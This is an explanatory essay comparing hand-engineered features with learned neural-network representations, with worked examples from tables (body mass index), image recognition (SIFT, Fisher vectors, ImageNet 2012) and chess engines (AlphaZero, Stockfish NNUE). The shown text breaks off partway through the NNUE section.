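# Learned representations versus hand-engineered features in tables, chess and image recognition

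## What is a feature, and who chooses it?

In machine learning, a feature is a quantity computed from the data that a model uses to make its prediction. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until its outputs come close to the known answers in a set of examples. For decades, people designed the features themselves and used training only to decide how much weight to give each one. Neural networks learn many of their own features during training. They have replaced designed features in image recognition and much of chess programming, but designed features have remained in use far longer for data in tables.

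*A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2012) uses the common example of a spam filter. Each email becomes a list with one entry per dictionary word, which is one if the email contains that word and zero if it doesn't. These entries are the features. Training takes many such lists, each labelled "spam" or "not spam", and produces a rule for labelling new ones. Somebody chose these features, and the choice leaves out word order and the time of sending, so the rule cannot use either.

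A hand-engineered feature is one whose formula a person chose before training. A learned representation is the set of features that a neural network computes in its inner layers, using formulas set by training. Both start from raw input, which is data as someone recorded it, such as the pixels of a photograph, the positions of pieces on a chessboard or the original columns of a table. "Raw" is relative, because every recording involves choices. Smerity's *In deep learning, architecture engineering is the new feature engineering* (2016) shows the word "overfitting" as a prefix, root and suffix, as eleven letters, as overlapping pairs of letters, as a row of zeros with a single one, and as a vector of sixteen decimal numbers. Even the letters reflect earlier choices, because an alphabet is already an analysis of speech.

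### Body mass index as a worked example

Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Heaton (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Feature Engineering for Predictive Modeling*, names it, along with wind chill, as a feature that human analysts built to make sense of how other measurements interact. Take three people:

| Height | Weight | Body mass index |
|---|---|---|
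| 1.50 m | 50 kg | 22.2 |
| 2.00 m | 90 kg | 22.5 |
| 1.60 m | 80 kg | 31.3 |

Suppose a model is given only the heights and weights of three people and has to predict which one has a body mass index above 25. If that person is between the other two in both height and weight, no single cut-off on either measure can pick them out.

A linear model multiplies each input by a number, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. On a chart of weight against height, its boundary between "above" and "below" is always a straight line. The true boundary is the curve

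$$\text{weight} = 25 \times \text{height}^2,$$

so a linear model can only approximate it. Over the ordinary adult range the approximation is rather good. A line that meets the curve at 1.50 m (56.25 kg) and at 2.00 m (100 kg) is furthest off at 1.75 m, where it puts the limit at 78.1 kg and the correct figure is 76.6. It classifies all three people correctly. Extend the line to a child of 1.00 m, though, and it gives 12.5 kg where the formula gives 25.

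A neural network places a hidden layer between the inputs and the output. Each unit in that layer computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and then applies a simple bend, commonly by replacing negative results with zero. One such unit is enough to put a kink in the line:

$$\text{weight} = 56.25 + 81.25\,(h - 1.5) + 12.5\,\max(0,\ h - 1.75),$$

where *h* is height. The boundary now consists of two straight pieces, and the largest error between 1.50 and 2.00 m falls from about 1.6 kg to 0.4. More units allow more kinks. Nobody has to pick the 1.75. Training starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the labels and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, many thousands of times, so that the kinks settle wherever they reduce the error on the examples. At no point does the network divide anything by a squared height. It ends up with something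 that behaves like the ratio on the range the examples cover.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, puts the difference between the two approaches into a pair of formulas. Most kinds of model have the form

$$f(x, w) = w^\top \phi(x),$$

where *x* is the input, φ(*x*) is a list of features and *w* is the list of weights that training sets. The features themselves stay fixed. A neural network has the form

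$$f(x, w) = w^\top \phi(x, v),$$

with a second and usually much larger set of adjustable numbers, *v*, inside the features. Wilson treats this as learning a measure of similarity. In the table above, the first two people differ by 40 kg and half a metre, yet on the index they are almost the same; the first and third are closer on both raw measurements and far apart on the index. Wilson's own case is a program that estimates which way a face is turned: two photographs of faces at the same angle can differ in nearly every pixel, and a trained network's inner layers can still place them close together. Networks have no monopoly here. Some other methods also learn their similarity measure, but Wilson considers networks relatively efficient at it when the inputs are numerous, and adds that the reason is not entirely clear.

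### What a designed feature can add

People use designed features for three different purposes, and much of the argument over whether they are still worthwhile depends on which purpose is meant.

A derived feature restates values that are already in the row, a row being one example in a table. Body mass index is one.

Other designed features bring in outside knowledge. A doctor might replace a child's height with its percentile on a national growth chart, which summarises measurements of children outside the training data. The percentile is still a function of the child's own age, sex and height, but without the chart a learning method would have to estimate that function from its training examples. Features often combine information from the row with outside knowledge. Body mass index uses the height and weight in the row, but the decision to square the height came from outside it. Similarly,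 the title "Master" appears in a passenger's name, but only a person who knows the old usage can tell that it meant a boy.

A cross-row feature draws on other rows of the table. *TabPrep* (Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates features for tables automatically, subtracts a group's average from each value or divides the value by that average, which turns a person's weight into a weight relative to, say, other people in the same town. It also uses target encoding, which replaces a category with the average outcome of the rows in that category. A row's own answer can leak into its feature this way, so *TabPrep* computes each training row's average from other portions of the training data. A model that processes one row at a time has no access to other rows when it makes a prediction, but it can absorb a group's average into its weights during training if the group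 has enough rows.

### Why restating the data can help

A derived feature adds no information. Anyone who has the row can compute it, so the probability of an outcome *y* is the same with or without it:

$$P(y \mid x, \phi(x)) = P(y \mid x).$$

With unlimited examples and a sufficiently flexible model, body mass index would therefore add nothing to height and weight. With real, finite data sets, it can help a good deal. A learning method that is given the index only has to find a cut-off, and the three people in the table are enough to narrow it to between 22.5 and 31.3. If the method is given height and weight instead, it also has to find the shape of a curve.

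How much harder that is depends on the model. A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time. Boosted trees do too, since they add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. So the boundary on the chart is a staircase for both. With steps 10 cm wide, the limit is still wrong by almost 5 kg at the tall end, and each further step needs nearby examples to determine its position.

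A model that can represent a function may thus still fail to learn it. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) described a more basic failure, in which a concept cannot be learned because the language for describing concepts cannot express it. A straight line, for example, cannot represent a curved boundary. Neural networks mostly avoid this problem, since even one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes. That theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them from a few hundred examples.

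Heaton tested the gap by generating ten artificial data sets, each with answers computed exactly from a known formula, and training four kinds of model on the raw inputs. All four learned the formulas that involved a single input, such as a logarithm or a square. Even with five hidden layers, the first with 400 units, the neural network failed to learn a simple ratio of two numbers to the accuracy Heaton required. Two tree-based methods learned the ratio but could not count how many of fifty inputs were above zero, which the network did easily. No model learned a ratio of two differences. Heaton used generic settings and spent little time tuning them, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a carefully trained network can do. It does show that a model with enough capacity in theory to represent a formula may still fail to learn it.

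Tschalzev and colleagues offer a reason why ratios are hard for models to learn. A linear model can already handle sums and differences, but division requires approximating a reciprocal, which grows without bound as the denominator nears zero. On their account, a designed feature reduces error when it captures, accurately enough, a part of the true pattern that the model would struggle to learn from the available data. A ratio unrelated to the outcome is one more column to overfit, that is, to fit to accidents of the training examples.

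### Inductive bias

Which patterns a model will "struggle to learn" depends on the learning method. Every method has an inductive bias, which *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) defines as what lets an algorithm prioritise one solution over another independently of the observed data.

Every learning method needs some assumption beyond its training data. Domingos considers a yes-or-no function of 100 yes-or-no inputs and a training set of a million examples. The inputs have 2<sup>100</sup> possible combinations, about 10<sup>30</sup>, so nearly all of them are unlabelled, and without a further assumption no method can do better than random guessing on those. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) starts from the same point, that logic alone doesn't force any relationship between the data one has and the data one lacks.

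Even a wrong assumption can help. Domingos describes a test in which a set of if-then rules generated the true answers. A simple method that wrongly assumed a straight boundary predicted better than a rule-learning method until the training set reached about 1,000 examples. The rule learner's assumption was right but weak, so it needed more data to avoid overfitting. Wilson argues that a model can be flexible without needing a lot of data. In his example, a polynomial with many terms, plus a penalty that grows with the order of the term, matched or beat both a low-order polynomial and an unpenalised high-order one at every size of training set he tried. He calls this preference for simple solutions, which rules nothing out, a soft inductive bias. However, his three test problems were artificial curves with one input, and a preference for simplicity helps only if the real pattern is simple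 in the sense that the penalty measures.

Inductive bias complicates the question of who chooses the features. Smerity's example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Training sets the weights, so the network learns what to detect. But people decided that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern should count equally wherever it appears, and Smerity considers imposing such a decision "essentially hard coding a feature". That stretches the word, since the designer has supplied no formula for any quantity, but the human contribution has moved into the architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers and connections. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes feature engineering as a way to use human ingenuity and prior knowledge to make up for what learning algorithms cannot extract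 by themselves. Representation learning, their alternative, also contains prior knowledge, but of a much more general kind, such as the assumption that complex concepts build on simpler ones.

### Three senses of "unintuitive"

People often call learned features unintuitive, which can mean three things. The unit may respond to something that no ordinary words describe. Or the feature may be easy to describe once found, although nobody would have proposed it. For instance, the hidden unit in the worked example measures "height in excess of 1.75 m", which is clear, but no doctor would propose it as a health measure. Or one unit may respond to several unrelated things, each of which would have an obvious name by itself.

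Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The last, in particular, may come from looking at single units instead of combinations of them. Bengio and colleagues explain that networks use distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity across many units stands for the input. Ten on-or-off units can distinguish up to 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, kinds of input, while a scheme with one unit per kind would distinguish ten. A single unit need not match a single concept, so a unit that looks like a jumble may be part of a combination that a person could easily name.

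### Measuring what a feature is worth

A feature's usefulness is separate from whether anyone understands it, and has to be measured. Two tools for measuring it recur in work on chess and tables.

Elo is a rating scale from chess. If two players have ratings *r<sub>a</sub>* and *r<sub>b</sub>*, the expected score of the first against the second is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_a - r_b)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of about 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. A draw counts as half a win, so many different mixtures of wins and draws can produce 64%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. The world chess federation, FIDE (2023), describes its own scale as arbitrary, and its official conversion table gives 0.64 for a lead of 99 to 106 points. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical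 model for chess tournament simulations*, mentions an analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 in which results departed from the official table. FIDE compressed its entire rating system in March 2024.

Researchers also use Elo to rate methods for tables. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that compares learning methods over many data sets, treats the methods as players and sets the rating of a default random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to 1000. *TILE* (2026) uses the same formula on another benchmark but sets the average of its 36 methods to 1000. In *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the method with the lower error wins each comparison, however small the margin, so a large Elo lead means that a method wins often, but not necessarily by much. Ratings also depend on which competitors are included, so a rating of 1600 on one benchmark cannot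 be compared with a rating of 1600 in chess or on another benchmark.

The other tool is ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures how much performance drops. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) tests two additions to a network for tables, attention residuals and gated attention, in every combination. The network's rating was 1115.6 with both, 1093.1 with attention residuals alone, 969.0 with gated attention alone and 822.3 with neither. Removing gated attention from the full network lowers the rating by only about 22 points, so it seems to contribute little, but adding it to the network with neither raises the rating by 147. The two components overlap, so removing either one from the full network understates what it can do alone.

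Ablating a feature can mislead in the same way. If researchers delete body mass index from a table but keep height and weight, the retrained model can rebuild part of what it lost. The drop in performance then measures only how much having the ratio precomputed helps that model with that amount of data. Measuring how much height and weight contribute would require removing all three columns.

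## What happened when image recognition switched to learned features?

In 2010 the best image-recognition programs computed features with hand-written formulas and used labelled examples only to train a simple classifier on those features. By 2013 most entrants in the field's main contest were training neural networks directly on pixels. The features they abandoned had taken a decade of careful work to develop. Fixed features have since beaten end-to-end networks in at least one setting.

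### The designed pipeline

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of brightness values, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. These values change with the light and with small movements of the camera, even when the object stays the same. Designers therefore looked for quantities that these changes barely affect. Two of the most widely used were SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) and HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), which both count edge directions in small blocks of the image.

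SIFT starts from differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose the pixel to the right of a point is 30 units brighter than the one to the left, and the pixel above is 40 units brighter than the one below. Brightness then rises most steeply at 53° to the horizontal, with a strength of √(30² + 40²) = 50. SIFT repeats this calculation across a patch, divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid of squares, and adds up the strengths in each square under eight directions. It splits a rise at 53° between the two nearest directions, giving about 41 units to 45° and 9 to 90°, so that the totals don't jump when the edge turns slightly. The result is 128 numbers, eight for each of the 16 squares.

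Adding a constant to every pixel leaves the differences between pixels unchanged. Doubling the contrast doubles those differences, and SIFT cancels this by rescaling the 128 numbers to a fixed overall length. It then caps each number at 0.2 and rescales again, so that a few strong edges cannot dominate. People designed the formula, but they used trials on images to choose the 0.2 cap, the grid and the number of directions, which then stayed fixed for every later use.

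A photograph contains thousands of patches, and a classifier needs one list of fixed length. The older solution, the "bag of visual words", sorted patches into typical kinds and counted each kind. The Fisher vector, which Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues describe in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, keeps more information. It first fits a set of bell-shaped clusters to patches from many images. For a new image, it then records how far the patches lie from each cluster's centre on average:

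$$g_k = \frac{1}{N\sqrt{\pi_k}} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \gamma_n(k)\, \frac{x_n - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here *x<sub>n</sub>* is the description of patch *n* out of *N*, and γ<sub>n</sub>(*k*) is the probability that it belongs to cluster *k*, which has centre μ<sub>k</sub>, spread σ<sub>k</sub> and overall share π<sub>k</sub>. A similar expression measures how the patches' spread differs from the cluster's. With 256 clusters and descriptions shortened to 64 numbers, the two expressions give 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers. Programs often repeated the calculation for the four quarters of the image and for three horizontal bands, for a total of 262,144 numbers.

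A linear classifier then computed a weighted sum of these numbers for each category. The earlier steps did not use labels, so although the clusters came from data, the features would have been the same whether the task was to recognise dogs or chairs.

People could still improve the formulas a good deal. In *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large Scale Image Classification* (2010), Perronnin, Sanchez and Mensink modified the Fisher calculation and raised its average precision from 47.9% to 58.3% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object. Average precision is high when the images a program ranks first for "dog" contain dogs.

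### How a network learns a filter

A filter is a small set of weights that a convolutional network applies at every position in an image. At each position, the filter outputs a weighted sum of the pixels it covers, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting map of outputs.

A filter with only two weights can illustrate the learning. Suppose it should output 1 for a dark pixel followed by a bright one, (0, 1), and 0 for two bright pixels, (1, 1). Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes them in small steps that reduce the error, here the squared error. With a step size of one half, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), then to (−0.25, 0.5) and (−0.375, 0.625). After twenty steps they are within 0.02 of (−1, 1). The filter now subtracts the left pixel from the right one, an operation that SIFT's formula includes from the start.

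In a real network, nobody specifies what an inner filter should output. The label applies only to the last layer, and the chain rule of calculus gives the effect of each earlier weight on the final error. Since a filter uses the same weights everywhere, its gradient adds up contributions from every position:

$$z_i = \sum_k w_k\, x_{i+k}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, x_{i+k}$$

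where *L* is the error, *z<sub>i</sub>* is the filter's output at position *i*, and *x* is its input. One photograph thus gives each filter thousands of small lessons.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The main contest was the ImageNet challenge, whose organisers describe its history in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. A program could make five guesses per test image, and its top-five error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

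The lowest error in the ImageNet competition was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, when the best entry used Fisher vectors. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network that scored 16.4%. The runner-up, which also used Fisher vectors, scored 26.2%. People often quote 15.3% for the network, but that entry was trained on additional images from the wider ImageNet collection, so the fairer comparison uses 16.4%, which gives a gap of about ten percentage points. By comparison, the best hand-engineered system did no better in 2012 than in 2011, although the organisers changed some of the categories in between.

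Most entrants switched to networks the following year. The winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. Object detection, which requires locating each object, switched slightly later. The winner of that part of the 2013 contest still relied on hand-designed colour descriptors and used a network only to adjust the scores.

### What else changed in 2012

Researchers had used convolutional networks heavily in the 1990s and then largely dropped them for other classifiers. One change since then was that far more labelled data had become available. PASCAL VOC 2010 had 19,737 images, while the first ImageNet contest, held the same year, had 1,461,406. Crowdworkers had checked the labels, so part of the human effort had moved from writing formulas to labelling photographs.

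However, the designed systems had the same photographs and also benefited from them. In *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Sánchez and Perronnin found that longer feature lists helped more as the training set grew, and they used lists of around 100,000 numbers. So the larger data set can explain the gap only if the network made better use of it. That seems likely, because the labels on extra examples could change all 60 million of the network's weights but only the last step of the designed pipeline.

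Training that many weights was practical because the Toronto team had written an efficient program for graphics processors. The team also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step to make it harder for a network to memorise its examples. They also trained the network on shifted, mirrored or otherwise altered copies of each image, a technique called augmentation.

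Augmentation can also improve methods without learned features. In *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014), Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues applied it to Fisher vectors as well as networks and found a similar improvement. Some of the published gaps between networks and older methods may therefore have come from training practice. The contest entry changed everything at once, so we can't tell from its score alone how much each part contributed.

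### Do the features work on other tasks?

At the 2012 contest workshop, researchers argued over whether success at labelling whole photographs would carry over to detecting objects in PASCAL VOC. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, tested this with a system they called R-CNN. It works in four steps:

1. A designed algorithm proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object.
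2. The program stretches each region to 227 × 227 pixels.
3. A network trained on ImageNet turns the region into 4,096 numbers.
4. A linear classifier for each kind of object scores those numbers.

On VOC 2010, the full R-CNN system reached a mean average precision of 53.7%, against 33.4% for a highly tuned detector that used HOG. A closer comparison is a system that used the same region proposals but described them with SIFT-type features, which scored 35.1%. Without a later step that corrects the position of each box, R-CNN scored 50.2%. It described each region with 4,096 numbers, against about 360,000 for the SIFT-based system.

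The network had learned from 1.2 million ImageNet labels that the HOG detector had never used, so the gap reflects both the learned features and the additional data. In further tests on VOC 2007, the HOG detector scored 33.7%. Features from the ImageNet network scored 46.2% without further training, and training the network further on the detection images raised the best result to 54.2%. Two earlier attempts to learn features, both for the same kind of detector that used HOG, had improved on HOG by only 2.5 and 4 points, so learning features was not enough by itself to produce the larger gain. The network's first layer looked much like designed features, since its filters mostly respond to edges and colour contrasts, so the advantage probably came from the layers above it.

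Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues took reuse further in *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014). They passed images through OverFeat, a public network trained on ImageNet, without changing its weights. They then trained a linear classifier on the 4,096 numbers from one of the network's later layers.

| Task | Best earlier system listed without a deep network | Network features | Network features with augmentation |
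|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kinds of object | 71.1% | 73.9% | 77.2% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 64.0% | 58.4% | 69.0% |
| 200 bird species | 56.8% | 53.3% | 61.8% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 80.7% | 74.7% | 86.8% |

The first row gives mean average precision and the others give accuracy. Without augmentation, the network's features scored lower than the older systems on three of the four tasks. The findings of Chatfield and colleagues suggest that the older systems might also have gained from augmentation, so the comparison in the last column somewhat favors the network. Even so, the result is strong for one set of features that nobody had designed for birds, flowers or rooms. Several of the older systems also used information that the network lacked, such as the positions of each bird's body parts or an outline of the flower. The best result on birds, 65.0%, came from combining network features with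 a designed method for aligning the birds' body parts.

### What stayed designed

People still chose the number of layers, the size of the filters and the use of convolution, and these choices affected the results. When Girshick and colleagues replaced the Toronto design with a 16-layer one from Oxford, R-CNN's score on VOC 2007 rose from 58.5% to 66.0%.

Later work showed that image recognition does not require convolution. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and learns which patches to combine, however far apart they are. It still applies the same weights to every patch, but it has no built-in rule that nearby patches matter most. When trained on about 1.3 million images without heavy regularisation (measures against overfitting), it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks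 of similar size. After pretraining on up to 300 million images, it matched or beat them. Similarly, Domingos's rule learner overtook a method with a stronger assumption only once it had enough examples.

Human labels have become less necessary too. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a family of vision transformers that learn without labels, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Roughly, training adjusts the network until different crops of one photograph produce matching outputs. The paper then tests the network with its weights frozen, adding only lightweight models, or none, to outline objects, estimate depth and track objects through video. The feature extractors it is compared with are all learned networks, with no HOG or SIFT baselines.

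Other researchers now build on such features. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) uses them to estimate the distance to each point in a single photograph, and improves the estimates slightly by adding a small module that recombines the network's features. *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses them to outline structures in medical scans when only a few labelled examples exist.

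### Fixed features under differential privacy

Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, found a setting in which the older approach won. Differential privacy limits how much a released model can reveal about any one training example. For any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models, the training method *A* must satisfy

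$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller ε, or "privacy budget", means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

Their fixed features came from a scattering network, which passes an image through two rounds of wave-shaped filters, or wavelets, at eight angles. None of its weights are trained. It turns a 32 × 32 colour image, stored as 3,072 numbers, into 15,552 numbers. On CIFAR-10, a set of such images in ten categories, a linear classifier on these features reached 67.0% accuracy at ε = 3. A convolutional network trained from pixels reached 59.2% at best, and a network trained on top of the scattering features reached 69.3%. Without the privacy requirement, networks trained from pixels did better than the scattering models.

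This is because, at each step, private training limits every example's gradient to a maximum size *C*, averages the gradients over a batch of *B* examples and adds random noise of typical size σ*C*/*B*, where σ sets the noise level. The privacy loss from a step depends on σ and on the fraction of the data set in the batch. With ten times as many examples, a batch can be ten times larger for about the same privacy loss, which makes the noise in the average a tenth as large. Training privately on a data set is therefore like training without privacy on a smaller one. Each step also adds to the total privacy loss, which is capped, so training cannot continue until the noise averages out.

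Tramèr and Boneh tested whether the networks did poorly because they had too many weights or because they learned too slowly. The number of weights did not explain the results, since the scattering classifier had more weights than the network on two of the three data sets, and shrinking the network on the third made little difference. Slow learning was a better explanation, because private training worked best with steps about a tenth of the usual size, and at that size networks learned slowly even without the noise. Models trained on scattering features learned faster because those features were designed in advance.

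Networks overtook the scattering features once the private training set was about ten times larger. Features that another network had learned from public, unlabelled ImageNet photographs did much better, reaching 92.7% accuracy at ε = 2. The experiments are therefore evidence against learning features from a small private data set, but not against learned features in general. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) also found that learned features beat scattering features under differential privacy.

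Later work has also weakened the result for networks trained from scratch. In 2022 Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 alone to 81.4% accuracy with a privacy budget of ε = 8. Tramèr and Boneh's linear scattering classifier reached only about 71% even without privacy protection. But a budget of 8 protects privacy much less than a budget of 3, so this does not overturn Tramèr and Boneh's finding for strict budgets.

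### Why images suit learning

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object or surface. Shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way would remove no information, and a network whose first layer connected every unit to every pixel could learn from the shuffled photographs as well as from the originals. A convolutional network would do much worse, because each filter would cover unrelated pixels.

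An edge or an eye looks much the same anywhere in a picture, so one filter can detect it at every position. A filter covering 7 × 7 pixels in three colours has 147 weights, while a unit connected to every pixel of OverFeat's 221 × 221 input would need 146,523. Sharing weights across positions also gives each filter more examples to learn from. The 2012 network applied each first-layer filter at 55 × 55 positions, so 1.2 million photographs supplied about 3.6 billion patches, many of them overlapping.

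SIFT, HOG and scattering networks also exploit these two properties, since they apply one formula to small neighbourhoods all over the image. Whether learned filters beat fixed ones thus depends heavily on how many examples are available. ImageNet provided enough, and features learned on it could be reused for tasks that had only a few thousand images.

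## What did chess engines gain by learning to evaluate positions?

Chess offers a cleaner test of learned features than the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which many things changed at once. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced the free chess program's hand-written formula for judging positions with a small neural network and kept the same search. The new version was about 90 Elo stronger. AlphaZero's win over Stockfish, which DeepMind first announced in 2017, is better known but is weaker evidence about features, because the two programs had little in common.

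### Search and evaluation

A chess engine's search generates positions that could arise over the next several moves, and its evaluation scores the positions where the search stops. Scores are usually in pawns, and positive scores favor White. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so three moves by each side can produce about 730 million sequences. No program can follow them all to the end of the game, so it has to stop earlier and score positions from unfinished games.

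The engine then works backwards from the scores, assuming that White always picks the highest and Black the lowest. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with much less work. If one white move guarantees a score of at least +0.5 and a second allows a reply that brings the score down to −1, the program can drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies.

Claude Shannon wrote in 1950 that chess had no known simple and exact evaluating function and probably never would have one. *Chess* (Cafiero, 2026), a set of university course notes, quotes this passage and gives the usual approximation, which counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. Hand-written evaluations add other terms to this count and take a weighted sum. Wilson contrasted this fixed-feature form with neural networks.

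In this example, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on b7 and pawns on a6, b5, f7, g7 and h7. The weights below are invented, except for the piece values.

| Term | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Mobility: squares the rook or bishop can reach | 12 | 7 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| King safety: pawns sheltering the king | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
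| Passed pawns: no enemy pawn can stop them | 0 | 2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | | −0.1 |

The formula scores the position as nearly level, with a tiny edge for Black. But if it is White's turn, White can checkmate by moving the rook to d8, because the three pawns that gave Black the full score for king safety also block the king's escape. Searching one move ahead finds this. A programmer could add a penalty for a trapped king, but it would be wrong whenever another black piece guards the back row, and that exception would need its own term.

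Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used this approach extensively. In slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processors, its designers said they aimed to encode every evaluation term found in chess books and to create further terms for every known weakness of computer players. They built the evaluation directly into chips. The machine had 480 of these chess chips and examined an average of 200 million positions per second.

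Stockfish did something similar in software. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists its features, which included trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety and bonuses for particular pieces on particular squares. Material had different values in the middle game and the endgame. The developers tuned the weights partly by hand and partly automatically, so data already played a part, as it did in the last step of the old image-recognition pipeline. The formula was reliable only in quiet positions, so the program played out any pending captures before applying it.

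Programmers had also tried neural networks. Giraffe reached roughly the level of an international master, and DeepChess that of a strong grandmaster. But a network took longer to compute than a formula, so the search could examine fewer positions. According to Silver and colleagues, no alpha-beta program with a network had been able to compete with programs that used faster, hand-written evaluations.

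### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero dropped both the hand-written features and alpha-beta search. Its input is a stack of 8 × 8 grids, or planes. For each of the last eight positions, 12 planes mark the squares occupied by each kind of piece, six for each player, and two more record whether the position has occurred before. Another seven planes cover information such as castling rights, bringing the total to 119, none of which describes mobility or king safety.

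The network outputs a probability for each possible move and a value *v*, which estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The search favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good values, or have rarely been tried. The network then evaluates the new position, and the search averages this value into the values of the moves that led there.

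Training starts from random weights. The program plays itself, with 800 of these simulations per move, and records the share of simulations that went to each move (π) and the final result (*z*). It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where *p* is the network's list of move probabilities and the last term keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 20%, but the search spent 60% of its simulations on it and the player went on to win. Training then raises the 20% towards 60% and the value towards 1. The improved network makes the next searches better, and those searches supply better targets. In chess this went on for about nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generating the games.

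People had still supplied the rules of chess, the layout of the planes and the architecture, which was a convolutional network first built for the board game Go. Convolution suits chess less well than photographs because a pawn has different moves on its starting row than elsewhere, and a queen can act across the whole board.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in December 2018, gave the full results of a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score of 57.5% corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo, although the many draws at this level compress the scale. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared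 with about 60 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and it beat a newer development version and a Stockfish with a strong opening book. The main match in the 2017 paper had only 100 games, played at a fixed one minute per move.

It is unclear how much of AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish came from learned features. AlphaZero ran on four specialised processors that Stockfish could not use. It also used learned move probabilities to guide its search, while Stockfish used hand-written rules for this as well as for evaluating positions.

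Evaluation errors also affect the two searches differently. Alpha-beta search chooses the move with the best score it finds, so if ten moves are equally good and the evaluation overrates one of them, it chooses that one. Monte Carlo search averages evaluations over many positions, which lets errors cancel. Silver and colleagues suggested that this averaging might be why their network worked so well. If so, the same network might have done much worse in Stockfish's alpha-beta search.

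Hand-written evaluation had not reached its limit in 2018 either. According to the Stockfish blog, Stockfish 11, which still used the classical formula, was 150 Elo stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. That figure and AlphaZero's 52 were measured under different playing conditions, so one cannot be subtracted from the other.

### Replacing only the evaluation

In 2020, Stockfish adopted an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. Yu Nasu invented this kind of network in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess. Its design makes it fast enough for alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor.

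Each input stands for a combination of a king's square, another piece and that piece's square. In an example from ICE Industrial AI's *NNUE*, the input for a king on a1 and a white pawn on c3 equals one when both pieces are on those squares, and zero otherwise. There are 64 king squares, ten kinds of non-king piece (five per colour) and 64 squares for that piece, so each player's half of the network has 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs. Almost all are zero. In the position scored above, only ten are nonzero in each half, one for every piece that is not a king.

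The first layer turns each half into 256 numbers. Every input has its own row of 256 weights, *W<sub>i</sub>*, and since the inputs are only zeros and ones, the layer just adds up the rows of the active inputs:

$$a = b + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} W_i,$$

where *b* is a fixed starting row. When the rook moves from d1 to d8, only two inputs change in each half:

$$a' = a - W_{\text{rook on d1}} + W_{\text{rook on d8}}.$$

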